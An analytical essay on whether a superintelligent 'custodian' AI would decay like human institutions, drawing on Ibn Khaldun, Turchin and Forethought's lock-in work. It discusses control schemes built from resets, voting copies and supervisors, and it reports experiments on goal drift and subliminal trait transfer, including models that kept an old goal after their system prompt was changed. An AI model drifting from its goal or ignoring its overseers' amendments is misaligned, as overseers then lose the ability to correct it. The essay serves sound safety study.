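# Theories of institutional decay from within, applied to a superintelligent custodian

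## What the custodian is and how a theory of decay can be tested on it

Institutional decay is the loss of an institution's purpose or competence through its own normal working. For example, officials give offices to their relatives, a safety agency comes to tolerate faults it once refused, or an empire pays more each decade for the same degree of order. Ibn Khaldun proposed a theory of such decay in the fourteenth century, and Mancur Olson, Joseph Tainter, Peter Turchin and Francis Fukuyama have published others since 1980. The institutions they studied vary widely, but human beings staffed all of them.

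Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed another kind of institution, a superintelligent AI system with lasting authority to protect humanity from catastrophe. Such a system, called a custodian here, would be far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every intellectual task. For centuries, it would stop engineered pandemics, prevent nuclear war and keep anyone from building hostile AI. It would have no equal, because a rival of similar power could defeat it. It would also be *aligned* at the start, meaning its goals would match what the people who set it up intended. The subject here is whether it would stay aligned.

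### Who has proposed such a guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early and fairly concrete version of the custodian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argued that new technology lets people do more damage with less money and education, that nobody can realistically halt it, and that government agencies are too slow to police it. He proposed a machine somewhat cleverer than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would block any technology that threatened its work and help to abolish disease and scarcity. It would resist changes to its own goals, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build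 a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also allowed for a permanent version that would prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence.

The custodian is more powerful than Goertzel's nanny, and its term has no fixed end. It is closer to one kind of *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines the word as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom pictured a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it would enforce a few background conditions such as security and leave everything else alone. He also warned against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human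 bureaucracies, such as rigidity and an urge to expand its own powers, though some would.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could feasibly pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. By artificial general intelligence they meant AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examined a weaker arrangement, a superintelligence with a constitutionally limited mandate that human institutions can suspend or dissolve and must periodically reauthorise. The hope behind these proposals also appears in general debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning,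 lists six chains from five speakers that conclude AI is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it.

### Decay as opposed to defeat, accident or a bad start

A custodian could fail for reasons other than decay. A stronger power could defeat it, although Forethought regards alien civilisations as the main candidate once an institution dominates the Earth. A physical disaster could destroy it, or it could have had the wrong goals from the start.

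The usual worry in AI safety is that a system will have the wrong goals from the start. The reference entry *nanny ai* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that programming a safe nanny would first require solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, a custodian is not an easy stopgap. The question of decay arises only after someone has built a custodian, so it assumes that this objection has been overcome. Rost similarly assumes a system that at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, and he still finds that the arrangement fails on several counts.

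Decay is harder to distinguish from defeat in human states, because a state weakened from within can lose to an enemy it would once have beaten, and the loss is recorded as a conquest. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the proximate causes of a state's end, such as conquest, coups and droughts, from the resilience that determines whether the state survives them. Similarly, the archaeologist Tim Kohler says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that outside shocks are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they bring it down.

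A custodian without equals would have no such enemy, and that makes its decay harder to see. Bostrom listed what normally limits the damage when a single state goes wrong: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade, some of its people leave, and better-run societies serve as models for reformers. None of these limits operates inside a bad singleton. A decayed custodian could therefore keep running with all its power while protecting people badly or not at all. A custodian's failure has to mean that it no longer does its job, whether or not it still exists.

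### The four places where decay could act

The custodian could undergo *value drift*, a change in an agent's goals that its original version would not have endorsed. Forethought describes one way this could happen. A custodian has to keep learning about the world, and if its values are spread across many heuristics and intuitions, as human values seem to be, the learning may change those values too.

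A system that guards a whole planet would also run as many copies and delegate work to narrower sub-agents. These copies and sub-agents could diverge, or a group of them could begin to serve a local goal at the expense of the shared one, even if the goals written into the original stayed intact.

The overseers are the people or bodies entitled to inspect, correct or renew the custodian. Rost compares them with the legislators who oversee a central bank. A bank that is opaque about its reasoning may still have to answer to a committee, and politicians can still replace its governors, so a weakness in one check doesn't disable the others. With a superintelligence, he argues, all of these checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance independently, so if they lose that ability, every check weakens at once. His argument concerns the size of the capability gap, but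 it also implies that a modest decline in the overseers' competence could do far more harm than the same decline in a bank's supervisors.

The fourth place is the protected society, meaning the humans under the custodian's protection. Rost describes how this society might give away its self-government without anyone breaking a rule. Legislatures see the system do its first job well and vote to give it another. A crisis pushes the system beyond its mandate, and the public ratifies the overreach because the system handled the crisis well. Each transfer may be democratic, but together they leave the lower institutions with little real power.

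Intelligence alone would not ensure that the custodian detects its own decay. Rost notes that institutions have trouble detecting their decay from within, and that better analysis does not help if the decay has reached the agent's own objectives or its relationship with the people it serves. An agent whose values have drifted would use those values to judge the drift. However, a digital system, unlike a ministry, can use error correction to preserve exact old copies of itself for comparison.

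### Why human members are the key variable

*Human members* are the people who staff an institution. They age and die, so others must succeed them. They want good positions for their children, compete for a limited number of posts, and have private interests that the institution was never meant to serve.

Forethought's account of why past states proved unstable relies heavily on such facts. Its four sources of instability are foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from inside. Ageing and death are a source of instability only if officials are mortal. A coup generally needs the army or the security forces to join in or stand aside, and if AI systems with the institution's own goals did the army's work, there would be nobody to defect. Goertzel used the same reasoning to answer the worry that his AI nanny would become a tyrant. He wrote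 that "power corrupts" is "a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems".

The economist Robin Hanson doubts how much this helps. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to the philosopher William MacAskill, he points out that firms, clubs and cities are roughly immortal but still change their values, and that software is immortal but consistently rots. His *Will World Government Rot?* explains how software rots. Programmers add features and adapt the system to new hardware haphazardly, parts that were once separate come to depend on each other, and each further change becomes harder, until the owners replace the whole system. This process doesn't depend on the ambitions of the programmers' children. But it does depend on haphazard changes, which human programmers made, so we can't tell from the record of software how a far more careful maintainer would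 fare.

Even if Goertzel is entirely right about the machine, two of the four places still have human members. The overseers may well be human, and the protected society is entirely human.

### The test

A theory of decay can be taken apart and tried on the custodian as follows.

1. List the mechanism's inputs, the conditions that must hold for it to work on a human institution.
2. Strike out the inputs that the custodian lacks.
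3. Look for substitutes, features of the custodian that could play the same part as a missing input.
4. Ask what the mechanism still does to the custodian's goals, its copies, its overseers and the protected society.

Succession is a simple example. A leader dies, and a successor with different ideas takes over. How much this matters in human states is uncertain. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who held that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggested that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, since deaths in office may be rare but still change doctrine when they happen.

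This mechanism depends on a leader who dies, a post that changes hands, and a successor with other views. A custodian does not age, but an upgrade is a plausible substitute for death, because whoever replaces the custodian with a new version passes the post to a successor. Goertzel wrote one such handover into his design. The mechanism can therefore still affect the custodian's goals for as long as anyone upgrades the system, and its copies whenever old and new versions run side by side. It applies fully to human overseers. Within a century of the founding, nobody who wrote the original mandate would be alive to say what it meant. The members of the protected society also change over generations, and a custodian might end up perfectly faithful to instructions that no living person would choose to write.

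The test can rule out a mechanism of decay that somebody has described, but not one that nobody has thought of. Forethought concedes that its own case for stability has this limit. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but it has no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift.

### The hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an institution fails in a given year, provided it has survived until then. To get the chance of surviving a long stretch, multiply together the chances of surviving each year:

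$$S(n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

Here $h_1$ is the hazard in the first year, and so on. If the hazard is 1 in 10,000 every year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. Because the hazard is constant, a custodian in its nine-thousandth year is as likely to survive the next year as it was when new.

Theories of decay amount to the claim that the hazard rises with age. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and rises by another 1 in 10,000 every thousand years. By the end of the period it is still only about a tenth of one percent a year, but the chance of surviving that long is roughly 1 in 400, compared with 37% if the hazard had stayed constant. The table adds two other hazard curves. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates for a real system.

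| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| Starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by 1 in 10,000 every 1,000 years | 86% | 0.25% |
| Rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000 over the first 200 years, then stays level | 76% | 5% |
| Starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every 1,000 years | 93% | 87% |

The hazard that rises and then levels off has the same shape as the one Scheffer and colleagues found for real states, though at far lower levels of risk. They applied survival analysis, the method researchers use to study the risk of death in ageing humans, to 324 premodern states across five millennia. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then flattened, which is why a few states lasted for millennia. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according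 to Washington State University.

This is the best quantitative evidence that states age, but it does not separate internal decay from other causes of termination. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the dataset, defines termination strictly as the loss of sovereignty for more than 25 years. It planned to classify each case later as collapse, transformation, conquest or dynastic shift. The hazard also does not rise with age in all human organisations. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* cites research in which the death rate of firms does not seem to depend on their age, although older firms grow more slowly.

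The optimists' case depends on a hazard that falls over time. Forethought suggests that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to become more stable, which would lower the hazard as it aged. If the hazard stayed constant, it would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million a year for the institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

Watching the custodian could not settle whether its hazard rises over time. A custodian whose hazard slowly rises has an 86% chance of getting through its first thousand years without failure, and one whose hazard never changes has a 90% chance, so a thousand years of good service would hardly favour either view. There would also be only one custodian to watch, whereas Scheffer and colleagues had 324 states. Any argument that its hazard will rise or stay flat therefore has to come from the mechanisms.

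## Copying, error correction and resetting as protection against decay

The custodian's hazard rate will stay flat or fall over the centuries only if something keeps its goals from changing. Forethought has the most developed proposal, which relies on the fact that software can be copied exactly, whereas people lose information whenever they hand it on. Writing slowed the loss, but the Bible's authors recorded too little of what they thought for readers to learn what they would have said about a dilemma created by new technology. A digital institution could store a whole mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, including in hard cases, and put new questions to an exact copy of it thousands of years later.

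### Why the old causes of instability might fade

Foreign intervention is the most familiar of the four past sources of instability. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire had existed for about a century when the Spanish and their native allies destroyed it. Foreign societies can also unsettle a state by example. Forethought cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A custodian without equals would face no foreign power on Earth unless it broke up into rivals, as some theorists expect any singleton to do.

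The custodian would not age, and copies in many places would let it survive any accident or assassination. Medicine might even end ageing in people, which would remove much of the turnover among human overseers.

New technologies have changed societies' values by favouring groups whose values differed from the prevailing ones. Agriculture packed people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Forethought expects such changes to end when nobody has any major technology left to invent. They could end much sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let its rivals win. Such a lead would protect better against the kind of change agriculture brought than the kind printing brought, because a new medium can change what people believe without changing who would win a war. The custodian might therefore keep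 its dominance and its goals while its overseers and the protected society came to want something else.

The last cause is internal rebellion. Loyal AI soldiers would rule out a coup, and a popular revolt against a united regime fails if the regime is sufficiently more powerful than the rebels. Forethought calculated that a dominant institution could afford to assign an AI system to watch each person, although it thinks far less surveillance would be enough. In 2022, eight high-end graphics processors, which probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, rented for about $10 an hour.

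The answers on rebellion and on technology both depend on the AI systems doing the work keeping their original goals. If those goals drift, a coup becomes possible again.

### Redundancy and majority voting

The simplest protection for stored data is to keep several copies and use the majority version. If damage strikes each copy at random, the chance that it changes the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. More efficient codes can make the chance of error arbitrarily small with a fixed proportion of extra storage, provided the message is long enough. Calculations need protection too, because a small early error can spread. A machine can split a calculation into steps, run each step on several pieces of hardware, and pass the most common output to the next step. A calculation of *w* operations then takes roughly *w* log *w* operations, which is practical even when *w*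 is enormous.

Forethought carries the same idea over from bits to judgements. A large number of AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would each decide a question separately, and the institution would follow the majority. Suppose that each of *n* systems errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the question has two possible answers. For odd *n*, the majority is wrong with probability

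$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, exactly two of three copies can be wrong in three ways, with a total probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.000297. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.000001. The chance that most of the copies are wrong is therefore about 0.03% with three copies, and about 0.001% with five.

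The result depends on the copies' errors being independent. Suppose instead that one error in every hundred strikes all the copies at once, perhaps because they share a flaw. With a 1% error rate, the chance of such an error is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and a vote cannot correct it because every copy gives the same wrong answer. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong.

| Copies voting | No shared errors | 1% of errors shared | 10% of errors shared |
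|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.011% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.010% | 0.10% |

Suppose the custodian makes one decision a year that would permanently corrupt its goals if it went wrong. Five fully independent copies would give it about a 91% chance of keeping its goals intact for 10,000 years. If 1% of errors are shared, five copies would give it about a 33% chance, and a million copies would give it no more than 37%. With more than a few copies, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared errors.

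Nobody knows how large that share would be, but it could easily exceed 1%. A deterministic program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so identical copies with identical briefings would share every error of judgement, and a vote among them would catch only faulty hardware. Forethought therefore wants the copies to hear the evidence in different orders and from different summaries. That varies what they know, but every copy would still have any flaw that was in the original mind.

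### Resetting and supervision

Voting deals with random error. To limit drift that builds up with experience, Forethought proposes giving power to systems that have changed little rather than to systems that have acted and learned for a long time.

1. The institution stores its goal as one or more minds that understand the mandate.
2. When an unclear or high-stakes case comes up, it starts several fresh copies of these judges, briefs each one differently, and lets them argue before they decide. The copies can also advise on how to brief further copies.
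3. Ordinary work goes to systems that aim to do whatever the judges would recommend. The institution tests them thoroughly on the situations they usually meet and often resets them to the tested state.
4. Some jobs, such as research, need a long memory. There, copies that have spent much less time on the subject check the worker and must approve each new insight or design.
5. Testers put copies of the workers through simulated crises and, where they can, read the internal computations for signs of changed goals.

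The supervisors in the fourth step only have to stop anything catastrophic, so they do not need to understand everything the researcher does. Similarly, a worker that intends to do what the judges want does not need to understand every nuance of the mandate, because it will ask them when it is unsure.

Resetting a copy removes only the drift that came after the saved state, and it also removes whatever the copy had learned since then. A judge restored to its state at the founding would need a briefing before it could rule on a case five thousand years later, and the more the world had changed, the longer the briefing would be. A long briefing would bring back the extended exposure to new information that the reset was supposed to avoid. Human overseers cannot be reset this way, because they have no tested state to return to. Forethought notes that resetting human minds would raise severe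 ethical problems, and that AI systems could have moral standing too.

Testing can miss a system that behaves well in every simulation and badly only when it receives an input that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Forethought proposes supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or looking inside it for the hidden intention. Forethought's testing scheme also assumes roughly human-level AI and testers at least as capable as the system they test. Copies of a superintelligent custodian could be capable enough to test one another, but human overseers could not. To adopt a more capable version, the institution would have to rely on many weaker testers checking one slightly stronger system.

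Some information might reliably make the judges disagree, or make the supervisors conclude that a better-informed copy has gone wrong. A cautious institution could respond by choosing a safe but inferior option and training simple systems to keep that information from the others. It could also stop inquiry into philosophy or new technology, both in its own systems and in the rest of the world. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years, because stability is compatible with complete stagnation. This would be terrible for the protected society, since the custodian would be keeping its goals by preventing people from thinking.

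### Correct processing can still change goals

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data faithfully and runs its programs as written. Forethought concedes that error correction offers no protection when a program runs correctly, learns something true, and ends up with different goals.

Suppose the founders told the custodian to protect every human being, at a time when each person had one body and one mind. Centuries later some people live as software, and some of those run as several copies at once. The wording of the instruction has not changed, but it no longer settles whether a person with four running copies counts once or four times, or whether deleting one copy is a death. This is an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent improves its model of the world and finds that its goal is still defined in terms of the old one. Forethought, which cites de Blanc's 2011 work on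 the subject, thinks this kind of drift is especially difficult to handle.

Voting is weak here because all the copies are learning about the same changed world. Disagreement among them would at least reveal a problem, but if they all reinterpret the instruction in the same way, the vote will be unanimous and the change will go undetected.

Forethought suggests three signs that a system has drifted rather than merely learned. The first is that its wishes plainly contradict a value that the original spelled out. The second is that an older, less-informed copy, given a fair summary of the system's reasoning, is sure that the system has broken a rule. The third is that its conclusions depend on the order in which it encountered the arguments. The second sign is the most useful in practice but also the least reliable, because an older copy may reject a sound conclusion when it lacks the evidence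 behind it. An institution that always sided with the older copy would block moral progress along with corruption, and Forethought acknowledges that its own methods suppress both.

Much of this would be unnecessary if designers could keep an AI's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, in something like a file that the system reads but never edits. The institution could then protect the file with ordinary redundancy. Human values do not seem to work this way, and humans are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study. But Forethought points out that shifting goals were probably useful to human ancestors, and that developers who understood how training forms goals could remove the causes of the shifts. I think the ontological problem weakens the case for the file even if separation is possible. If the file contained the instruction "protect human beings", another part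 of the system would still have to work out what a human being is, and that part would have to keep learning.

### Drift in language model agents

Forethought's essay first appeared in October 2022, before experiments gave some idea of how drift happens in real systems. Arike, Donoway and colleagues ran the first of these experiments.

*Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which four language models managed a share portfolio at a fictional firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before anything else, set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News reports and emails from stakeholders then pushed the model towards the opposite goal, profit, without ordering it to switch.

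The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each run with a baseline run without that pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. When the prompt just stated the goal, scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. When the prompt added that this was the agent's one and only goal, drift in this setting nearly vanished.

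In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, then go back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at choosing the new ones. The equivalent failure in a custodian would be leaving an emergency measure in place after the emergency had ended.

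Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they instead kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They concluded that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. The original goal stayed unaltered in the prompt throughout, so storing a goal perfectly does not ensure that a system keeps acting on it, at least in these models and for goals given in a prompt. The experiment did not cover goals acquired in training.

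*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models that included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. In a second simulation, where the models put emergency-room patients in order, nearly all of them recovered, so inherited drift depends heavily on the setting. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may resist better.

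A model that held steady with a clean record went wrong when it inherited a bad one. For the custodian, this supports giving supervisors less context than the systems they supervise. But any handover needs some record of what came before, and the predecessor that wrote it may have drifted.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt halfway through some runs, replacing the goal with its opposite. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This danger differs from drift because the system holds too firmly to its earlier goal. If a custodian behaved this way, its overseers could lawfully amend its mandate and see no change in what it did.

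### Traits that pass between related models

A second line of research concerns training one model on another's outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed badly formatted sequences and trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than before. The effect required the two models to share a base model (the same starting version) or to behave very similarly, a condition that a custodian's copies would normally meet.

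Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait survives repeated handovers from one model to the next. They trained three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls. Each copy produced 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on those that contained only digits and punctuation. That student then produced the numbers for the next student, and the process continued for ten generations. The three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to the test questions. The first students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untouched base model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

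Every generation in this experiment began as a clean copy of the original, yet the trait came back through the training data. A custodian that restored its copies to a tested state and then retrained them on its own recent output could undo the reset without noticing. The trait weakened with each generation, which is reassuring, but the decline slowed across generations two to ten, and ten generations were too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

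Behavioural tests could miss an inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation student and the base model, and added it to the base model's activity. The base model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. This check needs only the student and an exact copy of the original, so it supports keeping originals for comparison. However, the researchers had to know what to look for to recognise the result as a love of owls. A tester might not know, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) showed that a teacher's trait can raise a different trait in the student by more than it raises the same one.

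There is serious dispute about how far these results generalise. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Transmission was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% of the time without that prompt, against 8.9% before any training. Vo and colleagues also used LoRA, and they picked two of their three lineages because more of the teacher's output passed the filter.

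The artefact explanation has a gap, though, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They trained these through OpenAI's commercial service, and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. According to Vo and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues also proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up a noticeable trait, so it is compatible with the fragile results Nief and colleagues found.

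An obvious precaution is to build the supervisors from a different base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transmission is most consistent between models with a common origin, so using a different base model should reduce it. It should also lower the share of errors that the voters have in common. Traits could still spread, since one group that Vo and colleagues cite found that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between different architectures. The founders would also have to align two or more separate systems with the same mandate, and wherever the systems disagreed, somebody would have to decide which of them had understood it.

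## Ibn Khaldun's cycle of group cohesion

Error correction can preserve each copy's goals, but the copies must also keep acting together. Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406), a scholar and court official from Tunis, thought that dynasties decay by losing this unity. *Ibn Khaldun* (Alatas, 2013) describes his career at the courts of Tunis, Fez, Granada, Bougie and Tlemcen, during which he changed sides repeatedly, spent two years in prison and recruited tribes for several rulers. In 1377 he finished *The Muqaddimah*, the introduction to a history of the world, which explains why dynasties like the ones he served rose and fell. Its central idea is *asabiyya* ("group feeling" in the standard English translation), the solidarity that lets people fight and act together.

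### How a dynasty uses up its solidarity

The cycle begins among desert nomads. They have no walls or garrison, so they must defend each other, and a man who would abandon strangers in battle will stay and fight beside his relatives. Ibn Khaldun thought blood ties create solidarity through the close contact they usually bring. So clients and allies can come to share a tribe's solidarity, but a common ancestor known only from old genealogies does not create it.

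The more cohesive group wins power. When several clans combine, one must be stronger than the rest, and its head becomes the ruler. His own relatives then threaten him most, because their claim to rule is as good as his. He shuts them out of office, humiliates them and eventually kills many of them, and he fills their places with clients and hired soldiers. These newcomers form a loyal circle, but it is much less cohesive because they are not kin. The ruler's wider group also loses its share of the glory. Its sons grow up thinking of military pay as a wage, and Ibn Khaldun observed that people are rarely willing to die for a wage.

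Luxury weakens the army in a second way, by making soldiers more expensive. In Ibn Khaldun's account, tax revenue can't grow much, so the army shrinks at every pay rise. For illustration, suppose a state can spend 100,000 coins a year on soldiers and pays each man 10, so it keeps 10,000 men. When soldiers get used to luxury, the state raises their pay to 20 and can afford only 5,000. Another doubling leaves 2,500.

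Ibn Khaldun's *Excerpt from the Muqaddimah* describes the later steps. The ruler taxes goods in the markets, then confiscates the wealth of his own tax collectors, and then that of his other rich subjects. People in the outlying provinces notice the weakness and break away. Finally, a group that still has its solidarity takes the centre and begins its own cycle.

### Three generations of forty years

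Ibn Khaldun estimated that a dynasty lasts about 120 years, or three generations of forty years each. He set a generation at forty years because he thought a person needs that long to reach maturity. He supported the figure with the Israelites' forty years in the desert, which lasted until the generation humiliated in Egypt had died out.

The first generation has known hardship and shares its glory, so its solidarity is intact. The second lives in comfort under a ruler who keeps the glory for himself, but it knew the founders and retains some of their habits. The third has forgotten desert life. Its uniforms, horses and riding skills make it look like an army, but it can't fight off a serious attack.

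Ibn Khaldun's estimate of a dynasty's lifespan is loose. Alatas reports that when Ibn Khaldun checked his own family tree, he allowed three generations to a century. He also made an exception for dynasties that are not attacked, which may last longer than 120 years. This makes the theory difficult to refute, because a dynasty that falls on time confirms it and one that survives may just not have been attacked. The exception is also the case closest to the custodian. Ibn Khaldun expected an unchallenged dynasty to decay as usual, but he could not say when it would end.

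### The Almohads

The Almohads, a Berber religious movement from the High Atlas mountains, fit the cycle unusually well. They took Marrakesh in 1147 and built an empire that covered much of North Africa and southern Spain. Their first caliph, Abd al-Mumin, made the throne hereditary in his family and brought in men of his own tribe to counterbalance the mountain chiefs who had founded the movement. Ibn Khaldun expected a family's inherited prestige to be gone by the fourth generation. In that generation, the caliph al-Mamun seized Marrakesh with the help of Christian cavalry from the king of Castile, executed many Almohad chiefs and renounced the doctrine of the movement's founder. In 1269, after the dynasty had held Marrakesh for 122 years, the Marinids, a confederation of Berber nomads, captured the city.

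The match depends partly on which dates one picks. The Almohads lasted 148 years if one counts from 1121, when their founder proclaimed his mission. The Marinids lasted until 1465, 196 years after they took Marrakesh. A heavy defeat in Spain in 1212 also weakened the Almohads, and it's hard to say how much lost solidarity contributed to it.

The Hafsids, a branch of the Almohads in Tunis, ruled until 1574. Ibn Khaldun knew that they were lasting longer than his 120-year rule allowed. He explained that they had gained "another, new life" by recruiting soldiers from the Zanata Berbers and the Arabs, who were used to hardship, instead of from their own pampered people. He regarded this as a temporary cure. According to Alatas, when Ibn Khaldun took his first post in Tunis, the sultan ruled in name only and a chamberlain ran the state. So 120 years is better read as a rough tendency in one region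 than as a lifespan, and even there a change of recruits could postpone the end for centuries.

### Turchin's equations

In *Historical Dynamics* (2003), Peter Turchin, who came to history from population ecology, turned part of the theory into a simulation. He left out luxury and the number of generations and made cohesion depend on location. Groups gain cohesion near a hostile frontier and lose it in a safe interior.

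*Model 12*, an online tutorial on computer models of cultural change, rebuilds the simulation. The map is a grid of 21 by 21 cells, and each cell is a local group with a cohesion $S$ between 0 and 1. A cell is on a frontier if at least one of its four neighbours lies outside its own empire. Its cohesion then grows in each round:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + r_0 S_{t-1}(1 - S_{t-1}), \qquad r_0 = 0.2$$

In every other cell it shrinks:

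$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \delta S_{t-1}, \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

A frontier cell that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.118 in the first round and passes 0.5 in the twelfth. An interior cell that starts at 0.1 falls to 0.09 and keeps losing a tenth of its value each round.

Cells then attack their neighbours. The power of a cell depends on the area $A$ of its empire, the empire's average cohesion $\bar S$, and the distance $d$ from the cell to the empire's centre:

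$$P = A\,\bar S\,e^{-d/h}, \qquad h = 2$$

The attacker wins if its power exceeds the defender's by more than 0.1. The defeated cell joins the attacker's empire, and its cohesion becomes the average of the two cells' values. An empire dissolves when its average cohesion falls below 0.003.

| Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Turchin's standard values | Empires keep rising and falling |
| Power fades faster with distance ($h = 1$) | Several similar empires, the largest with about a third of the map |
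| Power fades more slowly with distance ($h = 3$) | The first empire fills the map, loses its cohesion and collapses, and no empire follows it |
| Cohesion never changes | The first empire grows to about 92% of the map and stays there |
| No cell can conquer another | The first empire stays at its original 16 cells |

In the run with $h = 3$, a single power rules everything, so it has no frontier. If its average cohesion were 0.5 when the last frontier disappeared, it would fall below the threshold 49 rounds later. But this collapse is built into the second equation, which removes a tenth of the remaining cohesion every round indefinitely. If cohesion levelled off at any value above 0.003, a world empire would last forever. The tutorial says that Turchin chose these curves partly for mathematical convenience. The simulation therefore shows what follows if safety destroys cohesion completely,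 but it is not evidence that safety does so.

### What the tests covered

Turchin mainly tested where empires begin. The book compares his prediction with European history up to 1900, and Turchin reproduces the test's 19 maps in *The Metaethnic Frontier Theory*. According to *Model 12*, European empires almost always arose in frontier regions, as predicted. Turchin later surveyed more than sixty empires that covered at least a million square kilometres at their peak, between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE. Over 90% of them arose in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi, where nomads and farmers confronted each other. Turchin's *Can Math Explain History* reports that a 2013 model, which used a realistic map and let military technology spread, explained two-thirds of the variation in the rise of large-scale societies.

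This is fairly good evidence that hostile frontiers produce large states, but much weaker evidence that safety dissolves them, because we can infer little from where an empire began about what happened to its interior three centuries later. Turchin cautioned that a model can reproduce realistic rises and falls and still be wrong, since other theories could produce the same pattern.

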